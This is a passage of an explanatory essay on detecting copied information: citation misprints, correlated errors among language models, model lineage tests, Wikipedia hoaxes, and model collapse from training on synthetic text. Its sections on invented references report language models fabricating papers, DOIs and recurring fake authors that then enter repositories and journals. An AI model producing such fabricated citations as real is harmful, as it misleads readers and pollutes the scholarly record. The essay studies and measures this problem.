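The book covers could show whether the author lists were right, but not whether the program had identified the real copiers. In *Global Detection of Complex Copying Relationships Between Sources* (2010), Dong, Berti-Equille and colleagues point out that the pairwise test can't distinguish a direct copy from a copy of a copy, or from two copies of a third source. The test also doesn't show which source copied the other.

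They suggest looking at other habits, such as how a shop formats authors' names. A shop that writes one author as "Loshin, Peter" and another as "Jonathan Lazar" may have copied them from two shops with different styles. This method detects contamination only if the copier doesn't make the names consistent. With it, they found 465 probable copying pairs in the same data, and one shop seemed to copy from 17 others.

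### Errors that people make independently

The formula assumes that an item's false values are all equally likely, which is often wrong. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) illustrates a faster version with ten sources that list the capitals of US states. Three of the sources give New York City as the capital of New York State instead of Albany, and for two of them this match multiplies the odds that one copied the other by about 47. But people often mistake the state's largest city for its capital without copying anyone.

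The bookshops had the same problem. Most of the wrong author lists that won the simple majority vote had left authors out, which two booksellers could easily do independently. If everyone who got an item wrong gave the same wrong value, a shared error in the earlier example would divide the odds of independence by about 4 instead of 40. Dong and colleagues offer an extension for false values that are not equally common, but it requires an estimate of how common each one is. Textual scholars have the same difficulty. The University of Helsinki's *Error, indicative or significant* notes that some now give each error a weight instead of simply accepting or rejecting it.

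Copied truths are harder still to detect. If sources 3 and 4 had agreed on five true values, their lists would still have been identical, but the probability of dependence would have been 0.71 instead of above 0.9999. Detection becomes even harder when sources are more accurate. If independent sources are wrong only 1% of the time, two lists that agree on 100 true values have a probability of dependence of just 0.69, up from the initial 0.5. This test is therefore unlikely to detect a publisher who copies an excellent atlas. The copying does readers little harm as long as the atlas is right, but nobody will know that the publisher's maps depend on it until it contains a mistake.

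Copying can also be harder to detect when sources copy only part of their data. In simulations with 25 honest sources, five of them independent, Dong and colleagues added sources that tried to establish one false value. Even a thousand of these false sources failed when they copied all their other data from one another, but six succeeded when they copied only half of it and filled in the rest at random.

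### Misprints in citations

The reference lists of scientific papers contain many accidental errors. *Read before you cite!*, a 2002 paper by the engineers Simkin and Roychowdhury, used these errors to estimate how many scientists had read the papers they cited. The two engineers studied 4,300 citations of a famous 1973 physics paper. Of these, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times.

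If each misprint began with one person, the other 151 citers must have copied theirs from somebody else's reference list. Simkin and Roychowdhury first gave the remaining 45 the benefit of the doubt and assumed that they had read the paper. With *D* distinct misprints and *T* in total, the share of readers is then

*R* = *D*/*T* = 45/196 ≈ 0.23.

But a person who copies a reference can also make a new misprint in it. They therefore built a model in which each new citer picks a paper that already has the citation, and either reads the original, with probability *R*, or copies the reference. In both cases he has the same small chance of adding a misprint. With *N* citations in all, this gives

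*R* = (*D*/*T*) × (*N* − *T*)/(*N* − *D*) = (45/196) × (4,104/4,255) ≈ 0.22.

This estimate assumes that the proportion of misprinted citations has stabilized. Starting the process from a single correct citation instead lowers the estimate to 0.17. The paper concludes that only about a fifth of citers read the original.

Someone can read a paper and still copy its reference from another paper's list to save trouble. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply to this objection that, before the internet, typing a reference from the original took no more effort than copying it, and that anyone who used a wrong page number to look for the paper would have noticed the error. They also stretch the word "reader" to include anyone who took the reference from the original or a trusted database. Their reply answers only part of the objection, because a scientist might have read the paper years before copying the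 reference. In a later article, *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, they made the safer claim that authors copy 70–90% of citations from other papers' reference lists.

Another objection is that misprinted citations overrepresent copiers, who pass on old misprints as well as making new ones. By the model's figures, readers account for about 10 of the 196 misprinted citations, or 5%. Their review *Theory of citing* (2011) accepts that the sample is unrepresentative, so the estimate of a fifth depends on the model being roughly right about how people cite.

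They also underestimated coincidence. They write that two people would almost never make the same slip, because a four-digit page number with one wrong digit can take 10,000 forms. The correct number is 36, since each of the four digits has nine wrong alternatives. If all 196 misprints were coincidence, each form would still appear only five or six times. One appeared 78 times, so there was clearly a lot of copying. But some of the repeats may be slips that people made separately, and counting them as copies understates how many people read the paper they cited.

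### Language models that make the same mistakes

Researchers have much more data on the errors of language models, because developers run hundreds of models on the same tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have given 33%. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% expected by chance.

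One pair of language models looks like a clear case of common errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions (some 3,000), and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. One model may derive from the other, both may derive from a third, or someone may have recorded one model's answers under two names.

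The usual 60% is harder to interpret, because models can share errors when one descends from another, when they learned from the same web pages, or when a question has a tempting wrong answer. If descent were the main reason, models from one developer or family should share many more errors than unrelated ones, but the difference is usually modest. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that handle both images and text, and found an average error correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them on a mixture of tests, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder one. Among small models making rough numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models and no clear effect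 of family.

More accurate models also tend to share more errors. In the 71-model comparison, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 percentage points more often, while coming from the same company added only 2 points. In the larger comparison, company and design mattered somewhat more than accuracy. Better models probably share more errors because they get the easy questions right, and the questions they still miss mostly have a plausible wrong answer. In some cases the official answer may be wrong and the models right.

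### Working out a model's ancestry

Developers often make a new language model by training an existing one further, and the owner of the original may want to prove it. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a statistical test that only requires sending questions to the two models and comparing their answers. The tester uses unrelated models as controls to see how much agreement to expect when neither model was made from the other.

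*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026), named after textual scholars' word for a family tree, sorts each model's free-form answers into a small number of possible decisions so that differences in wording don't hide similarities between related models. It also chooses questions partly for specificity, much as textual scholars look for errors that two scribes were unlikely to make separately. On 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, the method detected 87.8% of related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of unrelated ones.

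That is strong evidence when a particular model is already suspected of deriving from the source, but weaker evidence in a general search. If one model in a hundred derives from the source, slightly more than half of the models the test flags will not derive from it.

These tests also can't show who copied whom, a limitation that *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) notes in existing methods based on outputs. An earlier method, MoTHer, recovers the direction of descent but needs the models' parameters, which many companies keep secret. A model that learned from the answers of several others would pose a further problem, since it would resemble a contaminated manuscript.

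### Checking one model with another

People often check a model's answer by asking a second model, but shared errors make this less useful than it seems. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 65% of questions, and 2% of those shared answers would be wrong. Now suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.5 and they choose the same wrong option in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, which is close to what Chen and Kim and colleagues measured. They would agree on 79% of questions, and 9% of the shared answers would be wrong. The second model still helps, since the first alone is wrong 20% of the time, but the error rate on shared answers is more than four times the 2% a user would expect if the errors were independent.

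Consulting more language models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper cites earlier research that puts the typical correlation for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote didn't always select the right answer.

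Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that they all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Taking a vote among the models can't give the right answer when every model is wrong, so a user who knows only the pairwise correlations will overestimate the accuracy of a large panel. But the 5.2% represents only 17 problems, and a wrong official answer would also make every model appear to fail.

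Shared errors also distort the scores when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overrates models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marks their shared mistakes as correct. It also underrates stronger models, because it marks their correct answers wrong on questions it got wrong itself. They recommend measuring this bias for each pair of judge and model on questions with known answers. Where possible, it is better to use a check that doesn't share the models' errors, such as running the code or reading the statute.

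## How do false statements enter the published record and gain citations?

Wikipedia editors and scientists add references so that readers can check a statement against its source. This check can fail in three ways, all of which happened long before AI: the source doesn't exist, it doesn't support the statement, or it took the statement from the work that now cites it (circular confirmation).

### The inventor of the toaster

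In 2011 the cartoonist Randall Munroe coined the term "citogenesis" for circular confirmation on Wikipedia and drew it in four steps. First, someone adds a made-up fact to an article. Second, a hurried writer takes it from Wikipedia and publishes it. Third, a Wikipedia editor looking for a source finds the writer's piece and cites it. Fourth, other writers see that the fact has a source and repeat it, which creates more sources.

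A hoax about the toaster repeated these steps for ten years. According to the BBC's *Alan MacMasters*, it began on 6 February 2012, when a university lecturer warned his class against relying on Wikipedia, saying that a friend had named himself there as the toaster's inventor. A student called Alex then changed the article to say that Alan MacMasters, who was sitting next to him, had invented the toaster in Edinburgh in 1893. Because Alex had replaced one false name with another, undoing his edit would only have restored the earlier hoax.

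The *Daily Mirror* soon included MacMasters' toaster in a list of great British inventions. In February 2013 Alex gave MacMasters his own Wikipedia article, with a photograph of himself that he had edited to look Victorian. Inverse's *A long-running Wikipedia hoax and the problem of circular reporting* mentions some of the article's details, including dates of birth and death, a degree course at Edinburgh and a drunken moment of inspiration. Alex kept adding claims, such as that MacMasters had worked on the lighting of the London Underground. When the media repeated a claim, he cited their coverage as a source for it.

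More than a dozen books and the Scottish government's Brand Scotland website named MacMasters as the inventor. A primary school held a day of activities in his memory. In 2018 members of the public nominated him for the new £50 note, and the Bank of England included him in its list of 989 eligible scientists.

None of these copies added any evidence that he had existed. Readers could have discovered this by using Wikipedia's dated copies of the article to see that the claim first appeared there on 6 February 2012, then looking for earlier sources. If he had invented the toaster in 1893, something published before that date should mention him.

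In July 2022 a 15-year-old called Adam said on Reddit that the photograph looked edited. He didn't doubt that MacMasters was real, but other people looked further, and Wikipedia's editors nominated the article for deletion within a day. The article's many references had made it look reliable, but the photograph was the only evidence readers could judge for themselves.

### Invented people and an invented paper

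*Appletons' Cyclopædia of American Biography*, published in six volumes between 1887 and 1889, contains at least 146 biographies of people who never existed. Contributors could suggest their own subjects, the publisher paid them by length, and the editorial staff checked articles only for form. Dobson (1993), in *The Spurious Articles In Appleton's Cyclopaedia of American Biography*, blames a contributor for inserting a number of entirely spurious articles, though scholars disagree about who it was.

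The botanist John Hendley Barnhart exposed the first fourteen false biographies in 1919, thirty years after publication, when he was compiling an index of botanists and could not find these ones anywhere else. In 1937 the historian Margaret Schindler explained that the biographies had been so convincing because the invented scientists mostly visited real places and took part in real events, and the writer made only occasional mistakes. By 1939 scholars knew of 47 false biographies, but they had searched only the letters H and V systematically. Boese (2002) points out in *Appleton's Cyclopedia of American Biography* that a publisher reprinted the whole work in 1968 without removing the false entries or warning readers about them.

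Citation errors can also create authors who never existed. In 1887 the Czech physician Jaroslav Hlava published an article on dysentery called "O úplavici", which means "On dysentery". Writers who couldn't read Czech mistook the title for the author's name and cited "Dr O. Uplavici" in the medical literature. Clifford Dobell explained the mistake about fifty years later.

In October 2017 the citation database Web of Science listed 398 citations of a paper that does not exist. "The art of writing a scientific article", by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, was supposedly published in 2000 in volume 163 of the *Journal of Science Communications*. The publisher Elsevier had made it up to show authors how to format a reference. Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017) investigated the case in *The mystery of the phantom reference*.

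Nearly 90% of the citing papers came from conference proceedings, many of them in Elsevier's Procedia series. The citations came from a template that organisers sent authors to overwrite with their own text. Its sample reference list included the Van der Geer paper, and some authors forgot to delete it. Only a few hundred of the nearly 85,000 Procedia papers contained the mistake, but that was enough to make Van der Geer well cited.

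A forgotten template explains why the reference was in the list, but not why authors used it. Harzing and Kroonenberg read twelve of the most-cited papers that cited Van der Geer, and eight used it to support a statement on an unrelated subject, such as semiconductors or blood pressure. They suspect that numbered references hid the problem, because an author or editor who sees only "[1]" doesn't notice what it refers to. Two years later, *The phantom reference strikes again* (Harzing, 2019) reported more than 500 citations of Van der Geer. A Rutgers University blog (2020) reported 1,180 in Google Scholar, which covers more publications.

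Most of these authors seem to have taken the reference from the same template. Unlike the citers in Simkin and Roychowdhury's study of misprints, they probably didn't copy it from one another. In either case, a thousand citations count as only one source.

### How a claim gains authority

Real papers can also give a claim more authority than it deserves. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied the belief that beta amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, is also produced in, and injures, the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis. He collected all 242 English-language papers on the subject in PubMed, the main database of medical literature. They contained 675 citations that addressed the belief.

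Following these citations from paper to paper gives 220,553 different paths that support the claim. The number is so large because paths multiply much faster than papers. If a paper cites two reviews and both cite the same experiment, that paper has two paths to the experiment. If two newer reviews each cite both of the older ones, a paper that cites the newer pair has four paths to the same experiment, even though nobody has done any further laboratory work.

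Greenberg describes three ways authors gave the belief its authority. They cited papers that supported it and neglected those that weakened or refuted it. Many papers repeated the belief without presenting data on it. Some authors cited a hypothesis as if it were an established fact. He found the same habits in successful grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, where researchers sometimes used them to justify their funding requests.

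Neglecting contrary results did a different kind of damage from inventing facts. The papers reporting those results stayed in PubMed, but a reader following the references from a recent review would be unlikely to reach them.

### References that language models invent

A language model can produce a reference to a paper that does not exist, with a plausible title, authors and journal. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* reports that 35 of the 176 references OpenAI's GPT-4o generated for literature reviews on mental health were fabricated. The fabrication rate was 6% for major depression, a heavily studied subject, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder.

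GPT-4o also supplied a DOI, a permanent identifier that links to a publication, for 33 of the invented references. Twenty-one of these DOIs led to real articles on other subjects, so software that tested only whether the links worked would have accepted those references.

*GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that all of them invented references, at rates between 14% and 95%. Such tests measure what a model writes before anyone has checked it, so researchers have had to search the published literature to find out how many invented references get into print.

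*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN), where scientists post work before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles. The researchers searched for each title in an index built from two large databases and matched 95.1% of references. A language model then removed items unlikely to be academic works, such as news stories, and corrected titles that the software had extracted badly. This left 1.54% unmatched, which they looked up in Google Scholar.

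Some references had gone unmatched long before ChatGPT, because of odd formatting or because no database listed the work. The unmatched share stayed fairly stable until late 2022, so the researchers treated it as their method's normal failure rate and attributed only the excess to AI. For example, if 1% of references had gone unmatched in 2021 and 1.3% in 2025, they would have counted 0.3% of references as invented.

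By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which mainly hosts social science and law. Assuming the trend continued to December, Zhao and colleagues estimate that these four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The method can't identify which references are invented. It also depends on the normal failure rate having stayed the same, so if authors had begun to cite more obscure works for some other reason, the method would count those as invented too.

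The link between AI and invented references is nevertheless fairly convincing. Their steepest rise began in mid-2024, and arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing had more of them (correlation 0.44). Most affected papers had only a few. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. This looks more like many authors failing to check a model's suggestions than a few people producing wholly fake papers.

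Small teams and inexperienced authors had the highest rates of invented references. On arXiv, last-named authors whose papers contained invented references had published 62% fewer papers by 2022 than their counterparts on comparable papers, but they have since become much more productive.

Real scientists whose names appeared in invented references had published 69% more than those named in comparable real references. The real papers that language models suggest are also disproportionately well known. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an earlier test in which about 90% of the real papers GPT-4o suggested were among the most-cited 10% in their field. Scientists who rely on such suggestions will cite less of the lesser-known work, and audits of invented references won't detect this loss.

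### Why two audits disagree

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published another audit, *Fabricated citations*, as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. It also covered about 2.5 million papers, all from the part of PubMed Central that anyone may reuse. They checked only references with a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one article in the database. This left 97.1 million references and excluded the other 23%, according to HealthDay (2026).

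*Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), from CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, describes how a program then compared each reference with the article its identifier pointed to. If they didn't match and further filters found no innocent explanation, the program searched for the reference in four databases, including Google Scholar. It classed references it found there as having a wrong identifier and those it couldn't find as fabricated.

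The program found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. Most affected papers had one or two, but in one article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references the program checked were fabricated. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one in 277 papers had at least one fabricated reference in the first seven weeks of that year, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023.

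Topaz's team and Zhao report very different rates of invented references, but the difference is hard to see because Topaz's team counted per paper and Zhao per reference. Topaz's team found 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers and checked about 39 references per paper, so about 0.013% of references were invented. Zhao's rate for the same archive is roughly twenty times higher.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
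|---|---|---|
| References checked | 111 million from four collections | 97.1 million from PubMed Central |
| References left out | Those that seemed non-academic | Those without a PubMed identifier |
| What counts as invented | The rise in titles that no database contains | Each reference that fails to match its identifier and is in no database |
| Rate in PubMed Central | 0.27% of references (August 2025) | About 0.013% of checked references (end of 2025) |

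Much of the difference probably arises because Topaz's audit covered only references with PubMed identifiers. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier, so an invented reference was included only if a person or a program had attached another article's identifier to it. Most invented references may well have been among the 23% that the team excluded. The team estimated that 91% of the references it flagged were fabricated, but, as Practical Neurology notes, it didn't estimate how many fabricated references it had missed. Topaz's figure is therefore best read as a minimum. Zhao's may be closer to the real number, but it depends more on assumptions.

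Both audits put the sharpest rise in mid-2024. They are only partly independent, because both examined PubMed Central and used OpenAlex and Google Scholar to check whether references exist. A gap in those databases could have skewed both results. *GhostCite* examined different papers, from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* reports invalid citations in 1.07% of papers, and an increase of 80.9% in 2025.

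### Were these references there before AI?

One reply to the audits is that scientists have always cited carelessly. The Van der Geer reference in Elsevier's template ended up in hundreds of papers without AI, and neither audit can prove that a model wrote any particular reference. Topaz and colleagues say some of the rise may come from paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, and from changes in which journals the archive includes. CIDRAP mentions 11 papers with the same two core authors, published in one surgical journal in 2025, that together contained 15 fabricated references.

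The reply is right about individual references, but the earlier rate of fabrication was too low to explain the recent one. If the 2023 rate had continued, it would account for only about 7% of the fabricated references in early 2026. Even the 2023 rate may be too high, because about 9% of the references that the program flagged, some 360, were flagged by mistake. If the program made these mistakes at a steady pace, they would be roughly a third of the references it flagged in 2023.

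The older errors were also of a different kind. CIDRAP quotes the Lancet letter's statement that about one in four references in medical journals contains an error. These are mostly errors in references to real works, like the misprinted page numbers that Simkin and Roychowdhury counted. A reader can usually find the paper despite a wrong page number.

### Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen

Language models invent authors as well as papers, and they tend to reuse the same names. For *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini to make up experts, with 30 requests for a single person and 30 for a pair. Claude Sonnet 4 used the name Elena Vasquez in 66% of its answers to the single-person requests, and 23% of its answers to the pair requests included both her and Marcus Chen. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly used Aris Thorne (93%), often with Lena Petrova. The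 GPT models tended to use Elara Voss, with no regular partner.

The 23% figure represents seven of 30 answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 41%. Brzozowski and Chung also say that the names occur together far more often than chance would explain. The evidence for this is weak for Claude Sonnet 4. It used Elena Vasquez in 60% of pairs and Marcus Chen in 30%, so both would appear in 18% of answers even if it chose the names independently. The pattern is clearer across all nine versions of Claude, which gave 26 answers with both names, compared with about 13 expected if the names were chosen independently. The names became much rarer in later versions. Brzozowski and Chung think Anthropic suppressed them on purpose, but the figures don't establish the cause of the decline.

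The couple now appear all over the web. A Spanish-language website about volcanoes lists them as its experts, and another site lists them as faculty. Two sites can name the same couple without either copying the other. If their owners each asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a pair of experts, both would get this couple about 5% of the time (0.23 × 0.23). Anyone who used shared errors to trace copying would still conclude that one site had copied the other.

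The sites are still dependent sources, since both took the names from the same model. But an editor has no chain of copies to follow between them, and correcting one site does not correct the other.

The names also appear in academic databases. Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, lets people upload documents and gives each a working DOI. Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records there attributed to two nonexistent journals. The records were dated between 2020 and 2023, but the DOI registration agency had received 99% of them in March and April 2026. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers.

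Brzozowski and Chung stress that they found these records without searching for her name. However, they searched for two journal titles they had already seen beside the invented names, so her appearance is less surprising than it sounds. The second most frequent author, Liam Chen, had 74 papers, but his was not a name the models usually produced in the tests. The timing suggests that one automated operation uploaded nearly all the records, so they are better evidence of how easily someone can flood a repository than of how many people are doing it.

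### Do later papers copy the inventions?

Simkin and Roychowdhury's work suggests that scientists copy most citations from other papers' reference lists, so an invented reference could spread easily. Journals also remove few invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of these references remained in the journal version, though some may have been real but obscure works that editors had no reason to remove. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers in Topaz's audit, according to a press release from the University of Eastern Finland, a co-author's employer.

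There is much less evidence that anyone has copied the fabricated references. The same press release says that other articles and systematic reviews (studies that combine all the research on a question) have already cited some of them, but it gives no number. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of references that match no real publication but have an entry in Google Scholar, because the service creates entries from other papers' reference lists. A student who looked one up would find the entry and might take it as confirmation that the publication exists.

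Such an entry shows that the reference appears in more than one place, but not that anyone copied it. Several authors may have got the same title from the same model, as may have happened with the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". *GhostCite* found that models repeat some well-known titles across runs. To distinguish copying from repeated invention, researchers could compare the volume and page numbers. If two papers cite the same title with different page numbers, they probably got it separately, while an identical set of odd details would suggest copying, as it did with misprints.

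Zhao's audit also can't measure copying well, because it counted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it. Van der Geer's article would pass that test even though it doesn't exist. The more often authors copy an invented reference, the more likely the audit is to miss it.

Papers credited to the invented authors have gained little recognition so far. In May 2026 the search engine Semantic Scholar listed none of the 1,655 Zenodo records. On the networking site ResearchGate, a profile in the name of Mei-Lin Zhang had 35 papers, some with Elena Vasquez as a co-author, and no citations. But people can find these records with a search tool and read them, as they can the fake preprints about the invented disease bixonimania, so they are easier to cite in earnest than a title with no paper behind it.

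Fraudulent papers that do exist have spread into systematic reviews. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* found that 17 of 299 systematic reviews each cited at least three articles from paper mills. The US government cited one of these reviews in a 2023 rule that added uterine cancer to the health conditions linked to the World Trade Center attacks, though the decision may not have depended on the fraudulent articles. An invented reference should be less likely to get this far, because systematic reviewers have to extract results from every study they include. They can't do that with a paper that doesn't exist, although they could still cite it in the introduction.

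## Does training on AI-written text damage later models?

Developers train language models largely on text collected from the web, so invented experts such as Elena Vasquez can end up in a training corpus. The harm from synthetic text depends mainly on how much human text the corpus still contains.

### How much of the web is AI-written?

*74% of New Webpages Include AI Content* (Law, 2025) reports a test of 900,000 new English pages by Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools. The test found that 2.5% of the pages were entirely AI-written and 74.2% contained some AI text. Ahrefs used its own detector and gave no error rates. The higher figure is especially doubtful, because a page is counted even if the detector wrongly flags just one paragraph.

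The marketing agency Graphite counted only new articles that were mostly AI-written in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled newly archived pages and included those that people had written with AI help.

Other researchers used Common Crawl, a free archive of the web where AI developers get much of their training text. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled pages from the archive regardless of when they were written. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole websites.

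| Study | What it counted | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | New English pages with any AI text | April 2025 | 74.2% |
| Law | New English pages written entirely by AI | April 2025 | 2.5% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages written by AI or with its help | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles written mostly by AI | Early 2026 | 49.9% |
| He and Govindan | English websites written mostly by AI | January–July 2026 | 20.9% |
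| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, written or substantially edited by AI | July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language, written or edited by AI | August 2026 | About 24% |

All of these figures are well below the 90% that the European police agency Europol predicted in 2022 for 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

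The share among all pages is lower than among new ones because many pages are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. It can also keep rising after the share among new pages levels off. Graphite's figure for new pages has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Over roughly the same period, Visokay and colleagues found that the share of all pages rose by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 in the two years before. Most of the growth was on sites that few others link to. AI text was on 27.5% of pages in the least-linked group of sites, 11.6% in the most-linked group, and only about 6% on .edu and .gov sites.

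These studies all rely on AI detectors, programs that look for patterns typical of language models. Detectors' mistakes matter most where AI text is rare. In an example from He and Govindan, 5% of sites are AI-written and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the others. Even if the detector catches every AI-written site, about one in six of the sites it flags was written by people.

Known error rates can be corrected for. If a detector flags a share *s* of all pages, wrongly flags a share *f* of the human ones and misses a share *m* of the AI ones, the true share is

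(*s* − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*).

Graphite's three detectors wrongly flagged about 1.7% of articles from before ChatGPT as AI-written and missed about 1.1% of articles that Graphite had generated with AI as a test. Correcting for both errors lowers its estimate of the AI-written share of articles only from 49.9% to 49.6%. But Graphite didn't test articles that AI had drafted and a person had edited, so the real error could be larger.

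The two studies that covered pages of any age differ by more than their definitions would suggest. Both ran a detector called Open Pangram on pages from Common Crawl. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on 10% of English pages, while Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for pages entirely in English. Visokay's team left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, about 42% of the archive, but even if people wrote all of those, the English share would still be about 19%. The rest of the gap probably comes from how strong a signal each team required, and from the correction Visokay's team made for AI text that detectors miss.

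A second detector helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) tested two detectors on Wikipedia articles. Among articles from before March 2022, one flagged 39 and the other 31, with none in common, so these were probably false alarms. Among 2,909 articles created in August 2024, they flagged 156 and 96, with 45 in common. Visokay and colleagues also used two detectors, and decided against counting a third, the commercial Pangram 4, because its errors were too similar to Open Pangram's.

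### How rare facts disappear

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that can follow when developers repeatedly train models on model output. Suppose a body of text contains 1,000 equally common facts, and a model learns from a random sample of 1,000 statements. The chance that the sample misses a particular fact is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the model learns only about 632 of the facts.

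If this model then writes 1,000 statements to train the next one, it will leave out some of those 632 facts by chance. A missing fact can't come back, because each model learns only from what the previous one wrote. About 468 facts remain after the second sample, 374 after the third and 268 after the fifth. Each sample still contains 1,000 statements, so by the fifth, each remaining fact is on average nearly four times as common as it was at the start.

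Common facts are much less likely to be lost. A fact that makes up 1% of statements has only about one chance in 23,000 of being missing from a sample of 1,000. A larger sample is more likely to include rarer facts, but there are always some too rare for it to include reliably. A fact that occurs once in a trillion statements still has a 37% chance of being missing from a sample of a trillion.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues introduced the term in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They call this loss through sampling "statistical approximation error" and consider it the main cause. They also identify two other causes, which would remain even with unlimited data. "Functional expressivity error" arises when a model is too simple for its data. For example, a model that can fit only one bell curve to two separate clusters will treat values in the gap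 between them as likely. "Functional approximation error" comes from imperfections in the training procedure.

To test this in a language model, researchers took OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles. The model then generated a 64-token continuation for each 64-token block of the articles. These continuations formed a synthetic dataset as large as the original, which the researchers used to train the next generation. They measured each generation's perplexity on real text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Training on the real articles had reduced it from 115 to 34.

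Generations trained only on synthetic text became worse at predicting the real articles. The decline was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model produced a muddled passage about church architecture, the fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

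Some of this narrowing may have come from how the researchers generated the text. They used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of picking one at random, so rare phrases would have become rarer even if training had worked perfectly.

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with medical records in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They trained two models on real records, the older GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and the newer Qwen3-8B (eight billion). They then trained four more generations, each starting again from the original model and learning only from the previous generation's output.

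In radiology reports, the vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200, and by the last generation the sampled reports no longer mentioned masses, nodules or fractures. A set of 790 real clinical notes contained 656 different medical terms, while the four synthetic generations contained 464, 379, 303 and 222.

Qwen3-8B failed differently. On notes about glaucoma patients, its vocabulary more than tripled as it added irrelevant words, while the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% less common. A hospital that checked the model by counting distinct words would have wrongly concluded that it was improving.

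### Keeping the old human text

The worst of these results occur when each generation's training text replaces the last. Developers can instead keep the text they already have. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues added synthetic data to the real data in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), collapse no longer occurred. For linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, they showed that the error stays below a fixed limit no matter how many generations follow.

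The arithmetic is easier to follow for a simple average. Suppose a chartmaker averages 100 measurements of an island's longitude, and his average has an expected squared error of *E*. He then invents 100 measurements, scattered around his average as widely as the real ones were, and a second chartmaker averages only those. The second average contains the first error plus an independent one of the same expected size, so its expected squared error is 2*E*. If each later chartmaker repeats the process, the expected squared error after *t* generations is *t* × *E*, which grows without limit.

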